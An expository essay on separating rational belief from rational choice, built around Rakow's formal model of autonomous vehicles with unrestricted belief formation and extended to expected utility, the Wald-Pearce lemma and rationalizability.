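# Rational choice without rational belief formation

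## Rational belief and rational choice as separate standards

An agent's beliefs and its choices can each be rational or irrational, and an agent can be rational in one but not the other. A person or a machine may form beliefs badly and still choose the action that would be best if those beliefs were true. Decision theorists routinely study choice without asking where the beliefs came from. Astrid Rakow's *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) ("doxastic" means "relating to belief") presents a formal model of self-driving cars and similar safety-critical machines that makes the same separation. The systems in the model always choose the action they currently believe is best, but they need not have formed that belief rationally.

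A driver on a country road at night is convinced that a tree lies across the road behind the next bend because her horoscope warned her about trees that morning. She brakes. Her belief is irrational, since nothing in the weather, the traffic reports or her view through the windscreen supports it. But braking is rational given that she expects a tree and wants to get home alive. Another driver might form a rational belief and then choose irrationally. He sees a trunk in his headlights, so he has excellent grounds for believing it is there, and he wants to live just as much as she does, but he keeps his foot on the accelerator.

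The woman with the horoscope falls short in belief rationality, which depends on how well beliefs fit the evidence, each other and earlier beliefs. Her braking has choice rationality because it is the best action given her current beliefs and goals. Both judgments hold whether or not a tree is really there. If there is one, she was lucky, but that doesn't make her belief more rational.

Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey for artificial intelligence researchers, drew nearly the same distinction. People use a logical conception of rationality to judge thoughts, as when they criticise someone for asserting both a statement and its contrary. They use an economic conception to judge choices, as when they criticise someone for playing the lottery to make money. Doyle added that a choice can be economically rational without any calculation. An agent that copies a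 better-informed companion or follows a fixed rule chooses rationally whenever its action is the one it should most prefer by its own standards. The driver who brakes out of habit can therefore be choosing rationally.

### Three demands on belief

Rational belief has several requirements, and a person can fail one while meeting the others. In the horoscope case, the belief does not fit the evidence. A driver who believed at the same time that a tree blocked the road and that the road was clear would have incoherent beliefs, whatever her evidence. If she instead switched back and forth between those two beliefs from one second to the next, without seeing or hearing anything new, her beliefs might be consistent at each moment, but they would change unreasonably over time.

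Coherence matters because inconsistent beliefs must include at least one false one. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak on how hard coherence is for limited agents with as few as 140 logically independent beliefs, even though it sounds like the easiest of these requirements to meet. A full truth table for 140 independent statements has 2^140 rows, more than 10^42.

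Philosophers use possible worlds to state the demands exactly. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, at least in the respects relevant to the question, and a statement corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats being certain of a statement as being certain that the actual world is in that set. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether an object ahead is red or blue, or whether it is moving or still. If the agent then narrows the four possible worlds down to "red and moving" and "red and still", it is certain of the colour and undecided about the motion. Beliefs are consistent when all of them are true in at least one world.

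Besides ruling worlds in or out, agents often find some more likely than others. Philosophers represent how likely an agent finds each world with a number between 0 and 1, called a credence or degree of belief. Credences are coherent when they obey the probability rules: none is negative, the credences of all the worlds sum to 1, and the credence of a statement is the sum of the credences of the worlds in which it is true.

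Reasonable change needs one more notion, conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of E's probability that also belongs to H:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Bayes' rule is the same equation with the numerator written out:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In an invented example, 30% of the objects along a road are blue and the rest are red. A camera reports "blue" for 90% of the blue objects and 20% of the red ones. An agent that knows all this starts with the credences in the middle column below, and then the camera reports "blue".

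| Possibility | Before the report | After the report "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Object blue, report "blue" | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Object red, report "blue" | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Object blue, report "red" | 0.03 | 0 |
| Object red, report "red" | 0.56 | 0 |

The agent sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the report to zero and scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Its credence that the object is blue rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists coherence and this procedure, called conditionalization, as the two core norms that most Bayesians accept. Bayes' rule only relates credences that an agent holds at one moment. Conditionalization also requires that, on learning E, the agent take its old credence in H given E as its new credence in H.

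An agent can satisfy both norms and still respond strangely to evidence. Suppose two people each see a hundred ravens, all black. One becomes more confident that the next raven will be black and the other becomes less confident. Both may have been coherent throughout and conditionalized without error, because their responses depend on the credences they had before seeing the first raven. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians want a further norm that keeps the starting point free of bias. The dispute is a good reason to keep fit with evidence as a separate requirement, since coherence and conditionalization do not guarantee it unless, as subjective Bayesians hold, it requires nothing more.

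### Choosing by expected utility

The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act:

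EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, or any of them in a tie.

Suppose the driver's credence that there is a tree in the road is 0.6. Braking hard has a utility of −5 whether or not the tree is there, since the car behind may run into her. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the road is clear and −100 if it is not. The expected utility of braking is therefore −5, and that of driving on is 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = −60, so she should brake.

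Trees seldom lie across roads, and a horoscope is no evidence that one does tonight, so the probability that her evidence supports is, say, 0.01. With that probability, driving on has an expected utility of −1 and braking still has −5, so driving on is now the better choice. Expected utility theorists often take the probability to be the agent's actual degree of belief, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the mathematics doesn't require this, and one could instead use the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Choice rationality, as defined above, uses her actual degree of belief, 0.6.

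Decision theorists ordinarily set the evidence aside in this way. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, describe their subject as "a minimal account of rationality" that leaves open which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in the situation. The account still requires the agent's beliefs and preferences to cohere with each other. A textbook decision theorist will therefore object to credences that break the probability rules, but not to the horoscope.

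### Rakow's position

*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) assumes less about belief than that. It defines a system's belief as its internal model of the situation, a set of possible worlds, or "alternative realities", that each include a past, a present and the futures that might follow. If a car cannot tell whether an oncoming vehicle is fast or slow, its belief can include one reality where the vehicle is fast and another where it is slow. The system assigns no credences to these realities, so it does not compute expected utilities. Instead, it simulates its options in them and compares how far down a ranked list of goals each option succeeds, whatever the surroundings do.

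Rakow writes that a system that acts on the result "takes rationally belief-based decisions", but she does not assume that the system forms its beliefs rationally. For example, it may believe that an object is red although according to its observations the object is blue, or believe that an object is a house at one moment and a tree at the next.

Believing that the object is red violates the requirement that beliefs fit the evidence only if the observations, taken together, favour blue. In the camera example, if one object in ten had been blue instead of three, a report of "blue" would have raised the credence in blue to only a third, and an agent that still thought the object was probably red would have been reasoning correctly. A system that knew its sensor was unreliable could also reasonably keep believing that the object was red.

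The system that judges an object to be a house and later a tree breaks the demand of reasonable change over time, but only if nothing it observed in between accounts for the switch. Systems ought to revise their judgements when they get a better look. In Rakow's main example, a car misjudges the colour of another car from a distance and corrects itself when the two come closer. If no new observation explains the switch from house to tree, there is probably a failure of fit as well, since the same evidence can hardly support both judgements.

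Neither illustration shows incoherence at a single time. A system can be sure of a house now and sure of a tree a moment later without ever being sure of both. Rakow's way of representing beliefs makes plain contradiction difficult, because no possible world contains both a statement and its negation, so a set of at least one world cannot make both certain.

She leaves belief formation unrestricted because, in an engineered system, several components may jointly determine what the system believes, and possibly none of them is designed to make the result rational. She also notes in a footnote that one would first have to discuss what "rational" should mean for beliefs of this kind. Declining to assume rational belief formation does not favour bad beliefs, and she expects that designers may want to add requirements later, for instance that the system tolerate a given rate of misclassified objects,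 or that its beliefs be stable enough for it to replan only rarely.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Rakow defends this position only as a modelling assumption. An autonomous system has limited storage and computing power and can only approximate its surroundings, and the more freedom designers have in choosing the approximation, the more resources they can save. It may do no harm, for example, if the system mistakes a giant flower pot for a litter bin. Early in a design, engineers can therefore usefully ask whether any way of forming beliefs, rational or not, would let the system reach its goals with the planned sensors and built-in knowledge. If they considered only rational ways, they might rule out a crude one that would have worked and needed few resources.

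Someone can accept all of this and still deny that an act is rational when it comes from a bad belief. Rakow stipulates that a system is rational when it chooses actions that it believes promise success. But philosophers disagree about whether the driver with the horoscope acts rationally or merely acts in line with her own mistake. A stipulation cannot settle that disagreement, and neither can the expected utility formula, which works the same way whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.01.

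It is a separate claim that agents of this kind do well, and it is false as a generalisation. Rakow herself gives a counterexample. A car, Ego, wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car, but avoiding a collision matters more to it than making the turn. If the other car is hasty, it will be out of the way in time. If it is slow, the two will collide. Ego takes it as known that red cars are hasty and blue cars are slow, which is true in the example. However, its colour sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and Ego trusts the sensor. It therefore turns in front of slow cars and gives up the turn when the other car is hasty and it could have turned safely. Ego chooses rationally given its beliefs, but it "takes the worst possible decisions". An engineer who knew about the fault could install a rule that reverses Ego's choices. The car would then drive well, although each choice would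 be irrational given its beliefs.

It is not obvious that Ego's beliefs are irrational either. They follow its observations, contain no contradiction and do not switch back and forth. They are false because the sensor is broken and Ego has no information that it is. Better reasoning from the same observations, with the same trust in the sensor, would not have helped, so the accuracy of a belief must be treated as separate from the three demands. Rakow accordingly makes success a separate condition in her 2022 definition of an "autonomous-decisive" system. Such a system must choose by the content of its beliefs, and it must also do no worse than the best strategy that responds directly to the observations. Ego with the broken sensor meets the first condition but not the second.

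## A formal model with rational choice and unrestricted belief formation

Rakow's model separates what is true, what the system observes and what it believes. Engineers define what is true early in the design by writing a simplified model of the system's future surroundings, called the design-time world, and they judge the system's behaviour against it. The system has no direct access to this world. It receives observations, forms a belief, simulates its options inside that belief and acts. Its action changes the design-time world, which leads to new observations and a new belief.

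### The world, the goals and the observations

A design-time world is a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states and transitions. Each state's label lists the basic statements true in it, such as "Other is red", and each transition's label lists the actions that cause it. The system and its environment act simultaneously, so the next state depends on both their actions. An action that is impossible in a state leads to a dead-end state, which every strategy must avoid.

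The example of the two cars takes place on a grid four tiles long and three tiles wide. Ego, the car that the engineers are designing, starts at (1,1) and drives along the lower lane. Other starts at (4,2) and comes towards it in the next lane. On each move Ego either drives one tile forward or, only at x = 2, turns left and drives one tile. It cannot wait at the junction. A slow Other covers one tile per move. A hasty Other covers two tiles on its first move and one on each later move.

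| Moves made | Ego | Other, if slow | Other, if hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| 1 | (2,1) | (3,2) | (2,2) |
| 2, if Ego turns | (2,2) | (2,2), collision | (1,2) |
| 2, if Ego drives on | (3,1) | (2,2) | (1,2) |

If Other is slow, a turn brings both cars to the tile (2,2) on the second move. If Other is hasty, it leaves that tile just as Ego enters, and Ego completes the turn one move later at (2,3). So Ego should turn if Other is hasty and drive straight on if Other is slow. (A sentence in each of Rakow's two papers has these cases the wrong way round, but the moves on the grid leave no doubt.)

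Goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how a whole run of events unfolds. The symbol □ means "at all times" and ◊ means "at some time". With x_e and y_e for Ego's coordinates and x_o for Other's horizontal position, Ego's two goals are:

No collision: □((x_e = 2 and y_e = 2) ⇒ x_o ≠ 2)

Make the turn: ◊(y_e = 3)

Avoiding a collision ranks above making the turn. A run of events satisfies the list down to a given rank if it satisfies the goal at that rank and every more important one, so making the turn does not count if Ego crashes. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper that Rakow co-wrote, studied conflicts between vehicles whose goals are only partially ordered, so for some pairs of goals neither is more important. A ranked list makes plans easier to compare, because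 each plan gets a single score, the rank down to which it is guaranteed to succeed.

Rakow treats the manoeuvre as a game between Ego and an adversarial environment. A strategy is guaranteed to achieve a goal only if it does so whatever the environment does. The model contains no probabilities, so a strategy that could lead to a collision in one case out of a million fails the top goal, just like one that always collides.

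Observations are basic statements whose values Ego can read, and the readings may be false. In the example, Ego can read its own position and the colour its sensor reports. A broken distance sensor hides Other's position, and no sensor shows directly whether Other is slow or hasty. The true colour and the reported colour are separate statements in the design-time world, so the engineers can model a faulty sensor as a fact about that world. Hasty cars are red and slow cars are blue. If the sensor swaps the two colours at a distance but works close up, a slow blue car produces the readings "red" at (1,1), then "blue" at (2,1) and on every tile after that. The observed history is the sequence of readings so far.

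### Beliefs and the function that forms them

A belief is made up of alternative realities. Each consists of a world, built from states and transitions like the design-time world, and a set of states Ego thinks it may now be in. The paths leading to those states are the pasts Ego believes possible, and the paths leading on from them are the futures. Rakow represents each world as a graph because Ego has to simulate its actions in it, whereas logicians usually represent a possible world as a single point without inner structure.

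Realities can differ from the design-time world in far more than details like the colour of a car. Ego can believe that its actions have effects they do not have, or that it is in a situation that could never arise, and the realities it considers need not include the true one. For simplicity, Rakow assumes that the actions and basic statements in Ego's beliefs all come from the design-time world, but she notes that both assumptions are easy to drop. The model also leaves out beliefs about beliefs, so Ego cannot reason that Other expects it to brake.

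Memory is finite, so the engineers choose in advance a finite set of beliefs that Ego can hold. In the example, these beliefs cover roads up to six tiles long, junctions at x = 2 or x = 3 and several starting positions for Other. The engineers also give Ego a knowledge base, a set of statements that it treats as certain. Some are built in, and others may arrive during the drive from trusted sources such as a traffic control system. Here the statements are that Other is never beyond x = 4, that a turn is possible only at x = 2, that Ego started at x = 1 and that Other's type does not change. Of the layouts covered by Ego's possible beliefs, only the grid described above satisfies these statements.

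A statement in the knowledge base has the form Kφ, read as "Ego believes it knows φ". A belief satisfies Kφ if φ holds on every run of events from the start of the manoeuvre, in every reality that belongs to the belief. Whether φ holds in the design-time world makes no difference. For instance, Ego is certain that a car is hasty when the sensor reports red and slow when it reports blue. A belief can satisfy this statement even though it is false whenever the sensor swaps the colours.

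The belief formation function connects these parts. It takes the observed history h and the current knowledge base K and returns a belief B from the stock:

𝓑(h, K) = B

Since 𝓑 is a function, it returns the same belief whenever the readings and the knowledge base are the same. The definition places no other restriction on 𝓑, and in this sense belief formation in the model is unrestricted. The belief may depend on the latest reading, on the reading from two moves ago or on no reading at all. 𝓑 could be a careful reasoner's way of updating or a table filled in at random.

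### Strategies and best actions

A strategy prescribes an action for every possible history. The model has three kinds of strategy, which differ in the history they use.

| Strategy | Chooses by | Purpose in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-observing | The true values of certain statements in the design-time world | Shows what is achievable |
| Doxastic | The beliefs that the system has formed so far | Describes what the system does |
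| Possible-worlds | The history inside an alternative reality | Describes what the system simulates |

A truth-observing strategy can depend on Other's true type, so it could have Ego turn exactly when Other is hasty. Ego cannot follow it, because no sensor reveals the type, but it serves as a benchmark. Ego always follows a doxastic strategy, which may link any belief to any action, sensible or not. A possible-worlds strategy operates inside a belief and can depend on every fact about the reality it is in, including whether Other is hasty there.

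Rakow compares strategies by how far down the goal list they are guaranteed to succeed. One strategy dominates another if it gets at least as far, and a strategy is dominant if it dominates all its rivals of the same kind. This comparison is coarse. In the design-time world as a whole, where Other may be of either type, the strategy of never turning ranks as high as the strategy of turning exactly when Other is hasty, because both prevent collisions and neither guarantees a turn, which a slow car rules out. Their ranks differ only under a narrower belief. If Ego is sure that Other is hasty, its belief contains one reality, in which turning achieves both goals while driving on achieves one.

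An action is a best action in a belief if some dominant possible-worlds strategy chooses it in every state Ego thinks it may currently be in. To find the best actions, Rakow first merges all the realities in the belief into one graph and works out how far down the list any strategy can get in it. She then takes Ego's actions one at a time, blocks all the others in the believed current states, and checks whether some strategy still gets as far. If one does, that action is a best action. There can be several best actions. For example, if Ego needs fuel and is sure that filling stations are equally close on its left and right, both turns are best.

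Ego decides autonomously when it picks an action that is best given its current belief. It decides automatically when it follows a rule fixed at design time, whether or not the content of its belief supports the action. An automatic decision may also depend on earlier beliefs, but an autonomous one depends only on the latest belief, which must therefore include anything Ego needs to remember.

Rakow uses "autonomous" in a narrow sense that does not cover free will or the ability to reflect. It also differs from the levels of driving automation set by the engineering association SAE, which classify how a driver and a system interact. A car could be at a high SAE level and run entirely on fixed rules.

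### The same road with three arrangements

Suppose first that the sensor swaps the colours only while the cars are two or more tiles apart. A slow blue car approaches, and at (1,1) the sensor reports red. Ego concludes that Other is hasty and plans to drive one tile and then turn. After the first move, the cars are close together and the sensor reports blue. Ego treats the more recent reading as more reliable, so it believes that Other is slow and drives straight on. If Other is red and hasty, Ego first believes that Other is slow, corrects this after one move and turns safely.

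Ego's first belief is false in both cases, but this does no harm because driving one tile forward is the best first move under either belief. Ego has the correct belief by the time the best action depends on it.

In the second arrangement, Ego continues to trust the permanently faulty sensor described earlier. It turns at (2,1) and meets the slow car on (2,2), and it drives on past the hasty one. Ego picks the best action for its belief at every step, so all its decisions are autonomous.

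The third adds the engineer's rule that reverses Ego's choice at (2,1) and leaves the sensor and the belief formation function unchanged. Ego now does what the truth-observing benchmark would do, but automatically.

| Arrangement | Other | Belief at (2,1) | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps at a distance, autonomous | Slow | Slow | Drives on | No collision |
| Swaps at a distance, autonomous | Hasty | Hasty | Turns | Safe turn |
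| Always swaps, autonomous | Slow | Hasty | Turns | Collision |
| Always swaps, autonomous | Hasty | Slow | Drives on | Misses the turn |
| Always swaps, engineer's rule | Slow | Hasty | Drives on | No collision |
| Always swaps, engineer's rule | Hasty | Slow | Turns | Safe turn |

The rule works because Ego's beliefs, though false, still differ depending on whether the car is slow or hasty. If the belief formation function returned "slow" in all cases, no rule based on Ego's beliefs could make Ego act differently towards a slow car and a hasty one.

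Fixed rules are not necessarily the better design. If a mechanic repaired the sensor and left the rule in place, Ego would correctly identify slow cars and then turn in front of them. Rakow expects autonomous systems to cope better with new situations because they can extrapolate from a model of the world, whereas a fixed set of rules may not cover an unforeseen event. The situations that trigger a rule may also be rare, which makes the rule hard to check while the system is in use.

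A real system once computed its action properly from data it wrongly treated as accurate. *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies* (Jiang and Naumov, 2023) describes how an American Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile over Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The radar had measured the Scud's position and velocity correctly, and the Patriot was capable of intercepting it. But the system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with a slightly inaccurate value for 0.1, which introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After more than 100 hours of operation, the radar's clock and the launcher's clock were about 0.34 seconds apart. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the launcher pointed in the wrong direction. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

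Jiang and Naumov's logic gives an agent less freedom in forming beliefs than Rakow's model does. There, an agent that trusts certain data believes whatever is true in every state that matches its data and in which the trusted data are trustworthy. A belief can therefore be false only if some of the trusted data are not trustworthy. In Rakow's model, untrustworthy data can also lead to a false belief, but the belief formation function can return one even when every reading is correct.

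### When one belief calls for two actions

So far Ego has always been sure of Other's type. Suppose instead that the colour sensor gives no reading. Ego reaches (2,1) with a belief that contains two realities, one in which Other is slow and one in which it is hasty. The dominant possible-worlds strategy is to drive on in the slow reality and turn in the hasty one. This works inside the simulation, because the strategy can use Other's type. But Ego doesn't know which reality is actual, and it can perform only one action.

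Rakow calls a possible-worlds strategy indecisive in a belief if it chooses different actions in different states where Ego may now be. A decisive strategy meets a stronger condition:

There is an action a such that, for every believed current state s, the strategy chooses a in s.

The order of the two quantifiers matters. "For every state there is a good action" is true of Ego at the junction, but that isn't enough for Ego to know what to do. Jiang and Naumov make the same distinction between knowing that a strategy exists and knowing what the strategy is. Their definition also requires a single action that works in every state the agent has to take into account.

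Rakow's 2022 definition of an autonomous-decisive system contains this requirement, but the formal definition of best actions in her 2023 paper leaves it out. There, an action is best if a dominant strategy chooses it in at least one of the believed current states. Read literally, this makes both driving on and turning best at the junction, so Ego could turn while thinking that Other may well be slow, and the decision would count as autonomous. Her accompanying text shows that she did not intend this. She calls a choice in such a position "a gamble" and requires a decisive strategy, and her procedure for finding the best actions tests each action in all the believed current states at once.

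The requirement of a single action for all the believed current states is needed even if Ego never forms a belief in which it is undecided, as Rakow assumes. Suppose Ego is looking for the nearest filling station. In one reality there is a station straight ahead and another equally close on the left. In the other there is only the one ahead. Driving ahead works in both, so Ego is not undecided. But a strategy that turns left in the first reality and drives ahead in the second also succeeds in both, so it is dominant. Under the literal 2023 definition, turning left is then a best action, even though it does not lead to a station in the second reality. The single-action requirement excludes turning left.

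Engineers can deal with real indecision by adding sensors or knowledge so that Ego forms more definite beliefs, or by weakening its goals, for instance to "if you are uncertain, choose the safe option". An example in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019) combines caution with new information. A car's radar indicates that another car is fast, but its lidar, which measures with laser light, indicates that it is slow. The first car therefore considers both worlds where the other car is fast and worlds where it is slow. Keeping its lane and speed is a good move in all of them, since the first car can still stop and wait later. If the other car then announces how fast it will go in its next three steps, the first car discards every world that conflicts with the announcement and finds a strategy that works in the rest.

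Whether Ego is undecided at the junction depends on a detail of the model. Rakow's definition of dominance compares strategies in each reality separately. Turning is better in the hasty reality and driving on is better in the slow one, so no action is best in both and Ego is undecided. Her procedure, however, merges the realities and compares what each strategy can guarantee across all of them. No strategy can guarantee a turn, because Other may be slow. The most that Ego can guarantee is to avoid a collision, which it does by driving on, so the procedure gives this cautious action as the only best one. The two tests agree when Ego believes that the only filling station is either on its left or on its right. Each reality then allows full success, but no single turn achieves it in both, so Ego is undecided on either test.

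A system may still perform well automatically when it cannot decide autonomously. In another of Rakow's variants, Ego doesn't know whether it started at x = 1 or x = 2. It has no single best action because it should drive on in one reality and turn at once in the other. An engineer who knows that Ego starts at x = 1, but did not put this into the knowledge base, can write a rule that makes Ego drive forward first and then turn or drive on, depending on what Ego believed at the outset. Ego then does as well as any strategy allows, even though its current belief does not single out the action.

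### Conditions on belief that the model brings back

So far, the belief formation function could return any belief in the stock. Rakow places three conditions on the function before she arrives at a system that succeeds.

The function must be knowledge-consistent, meaning that every belief it returns satisfies Ego's current knowledge base. Engineers can make this condition as strong as they like. If they put a statement about Other's type into the knowledge base at every state, Ego must believe it, even if it is false. If two trusted sources send contradictory statements, no belief can satisfy both, so no function can meet the condition.

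Knowledge consistency applies to each belief separately. Ego's knowledge base includes the fact that Other's type never changes, yet in the first sensor arrangement Ego believes that Other is hasty and, a moment later, that it is slow. Both beliefs are consistent with the knowledge base because each describes a car whose type stays the same throughout. The language of the knowledge base cannot express constraints on a sequence of beliefs.

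Rakow also assumes that every belief the function returns permits a decision, so that at least one dominant strategy is decisive in it. In 2022 this was part of the definition of an autonomous-decisive system, and in 2023 it became a separate assumption. The assumption can conflict with belief rationality. When the colour sensor gives no reading, a rational believer without other evidence would leave open whether Other is slow or hasty. But if strategies are compared in each reality separately, that belief leaves Ego undecided at the junction, so the function cannot return it there. Unless the engineers change the sensors, the knowledge base or the goals, the function has to return a definite belief that the evidence does not support.

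The remaining condition is success, which the 2022 paper measures against truth-observing strategies restricted to Ego's own observations, and the 2023 paper against ones with access to the full truth. Rakow proves that an algorithm can determine whether any knowledge-consistent function meets this condition and, if so, construct one. The function it finds need not be rational. Without a colour reading, a function that always returned "Other is slow" would meet all three conditions. Ego would have a definite belief at every step, would drive straight on past every car and would never collide. Since no strategy can guarantee the turn against a slow car, the worst-case comparison would rank this function level with a strategy with access to the full truth.

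## What rational choice alone requires of an agent

If an agent may believe anything, rational choice can seem to require nothing of the agent. Whatever the agent does, a critic can invent a belief that would have made it the best action, so we would learn nothing about an act by calling it rational.

The objection is correct if there are no constraints on the agent's goals or beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that every option maximises expected utility for some pair of probability and utility functions. For instance, an agent that values all outcomes equally can rationally choose any option. But the objection fails once the goals are fixed. For the driver with the horoscope, braking has a utility of −5 whether or not a tree lies across the road, while driving on has a utility of −100 if there is a tree and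 0 if there isn't. Braking is best if she gives the tree a probability of at least 0.05, and driving on is best if she gives it at most 0.05, so some belief justifies each. Suppose she could also steer into a ditch, with a utility of −50 in both cases. Braking is better than that by 45 either way, so no degree of belief in the tree makes the ditch her best choice.

### Acts that no belief can justify

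The ditch is easy to exclude because braking is better in every case. Sometimes no belief can justify an act even though none of the alternatives is always better. Consider three invented bets on tomorrow's weather, with payoffs in utility:

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is never the best bet, even though it is better than A if it stays dry and better than B if it rains. If p is the agent's probability of rain, A is worth 10p and B is worth 10(1 − p). Either p or 1 − p is at least 0.5, so A or B is always worth at least 5, while C is worth only 4.

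The agent could also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. Before the toss, this plan has an expected utility of 5 whether it rains or stays dry, so it beats C in both states. Game theorists call such a plan a mixture. A mixture strictly dominates an act if its expected utility is higher than the act's in every state. Here, any mixture of A and B in which A's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 strictly dominates C.

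In a problem with finitely many acts and states, an act is best for at least one probability belief exactly when no mixture of acts strictly dominates it. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) presents this as the Wald-Pearce lemma, after work by Wald in 1949 and Pearce in 1984.

One direction of the proof is short. If a mixture is better than C in every state, it is better than C on average, whatever probabilities the agent gives the states. The mixture's value is an average of the values of the acts in it, so at least one of those acts must be better than C on average.

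The other direction uses an imaginary game. An opponent picks the belief that makes C look as good as possible, and the agent picks the alternative, perhaps a mixture, that beats C by as much as possible. In the example, the opponent's best pick is p = 0.5, where A and B each beat C by 1. The agent's best pick is the fair coin, which beats C by 1 whatever the opponent does. The two margins are equal because, by the minimax theorem, it makes no difference in such a game which side commits first. So if for every belief some alternative beats C, then a single mixture beats C under all beliefs. These beliefs include certainty of rain and certainty of dry weather, so the mixture is better than C in every state.

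If C pays 6 instead of 4, A is worth more than C only if the probability of rain, p, is above 0.6, and B only if p is below 0.4, so C is best for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. If C pays exactly 5, it ties with A and B at p = 0.5 and is never the only best act. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) contains the matching result that an act is the only best one for some belief exactly when no mixture of the other acts is at least as good in every state.

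The mixtures are essential because a strategy may never be a best response even though no single strategy dominates it. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a game with such a strategy, and C at 4 is another example. The *Primer* also gives a strategy that is a best response to one belief even though another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. A bet D that pays 10 if it rains and −5 if it stays dry would be like this. A is the safer bet, but D is just as good for an agent that is certain of rain. An agent that is certain when it shouldn't be can therefore take a pointless risk without choosing irrationally.

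In a one-off choice, requiring an agent's belief to come from evidence would not rule out any more acts. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* points out that an act that is best given a belief reached from evidence is also best for an agent that held that belief from the start and learned nothing. From a single act, we can therefore rule out some beliefs but cannot tell how the agent formed the one it has.

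### What limits the beliefs in Rakow's model

C is never the best choice for an agent that knows what each bet pays, but an agent that wrongly thinks C pays 20 will rationally choose it. Likewise, the driver would have good reason to steer into the ditch if she mistook it for a smooth side road. The reply to the emptiness objection therefore works only if something limits what the agent can believe about its own actions. In the Wald-Pearce result, the payoff table sets this limit. In Rakow's model, where Ego can be wrong about the effects of its actions, the limit comes from Ego's finite stock of beliefs and its knowledge base.

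Rakow's algorithm for searching for a successful belief formation function depends on this limit. It first works out the best actions for every belief in the stock. Then, for each state of the design-time world and each action Ego could take there, it looks for beliefs that satisfy the current knowledge base and make that action best. If it finds any, it replaces the action's label with those beliefs, so that a strategy in the new graph picks beliefs instead of actions. If it finds none, it redirects the action to the dead-end state because the action is "no rational choice".

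If the engineers added to the knowledge base that Other is always slow, no permitted belief would justify turning at the junction. A larger stock of beliefs, by contrast, can only add to the actions that Ego can justify. The engineers therefore partly determine how much rational choice requires of Ego.

The Wald-Pearce result does not apply to Rakow's model, because her system has no probabilities and compares options by what they guarantee. Suppose such an agent faces the three bets, with C paying 4, and thinks both rain and dry weather possible. It chooses C, since A and B each guarantee only 0. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B doesn't raise that guarantee, because the agent still ends up with one of them and may get nothing. C is therefore the only justified choice for this agent, although no belief would justify it for an agent that maximises expected utility.

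### Believing that others choose rationally

Game theorists separate belief from choice in the same way. They call a player rational if the player's strategy is a best response to their belief about what the others will do. The belief does not have to be correct. *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007) allows different kinds of belief, such as separate probabilities for each opponent's strategies or probabilities for combinations of the opponents' strategies.

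In a two-player game, the opponent's strategies take the place of the weather. Suppose Ann chooses among A, B and C while Bob chooses Left or Right. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first and Bob's second.

| Ann's choice | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 3 | 0, 2 |
| B | 0, 3 | 10, 2 |
| C | 4, 0 | 4, 5 |

If Ann is rational, she does not choose C. Right is a best response for Bob only if he gives C a probability of at least 1/6, so if he is rational and believes that Ann is too, he chooses Left. If Ann believes all this about Bob, she expects Left and chooses A. B is a best response to the belief that Bob chooses Right. That belief breaks none of the probability rules, and Ann has to give it up only because it conflicts with what she believes about Bob's reasoning.

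Common belief in rationality means that all players are rational, all believe that all are rational, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Game theorists call the strategies compatible with this belief rationalizable. In a finite two-player game, these are the strategies that remain after repeatedly deleting every strategy that a mixed strategy strictly dominates, until no more can be deleted. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* traces the link between deletion and best responses to Pearce's 1984 result. With more than two players, the strategies that survive deletion match the rationalizable ones only if a player's beliefs may treat the opponents' choices as correlated.

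Common belief in rationality does not make beliefs true. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both pull over to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they collide. Each driver does best to pull to the side he expects the other to choose, and either expectation is compatible with the other driver's being rational. If one expects left and the other expects right, they collide, even though both chose rationally and each believed that the other would. Rationalizability restricts what players can believe about each other's reasoning, but a player can still rely on a horoscope for the weather or on a broken sensor for the colour of a car.

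### From consistent choices to probabilities

Several choices together restrict belief more than one does, because the same belief has to justify them all. If C again pays 6, an agent that prefers A to C must give rain a probability above 0.6, and an agent that prefers B to C must give it one below 0.4. Each preference is reasonable alone, but no belief justifies both. An agent with both preferences and two C bets would swap one bet for A and the other for B, and end up with 10 instead of 12 whatever the weather, which is a simple Dutch book.

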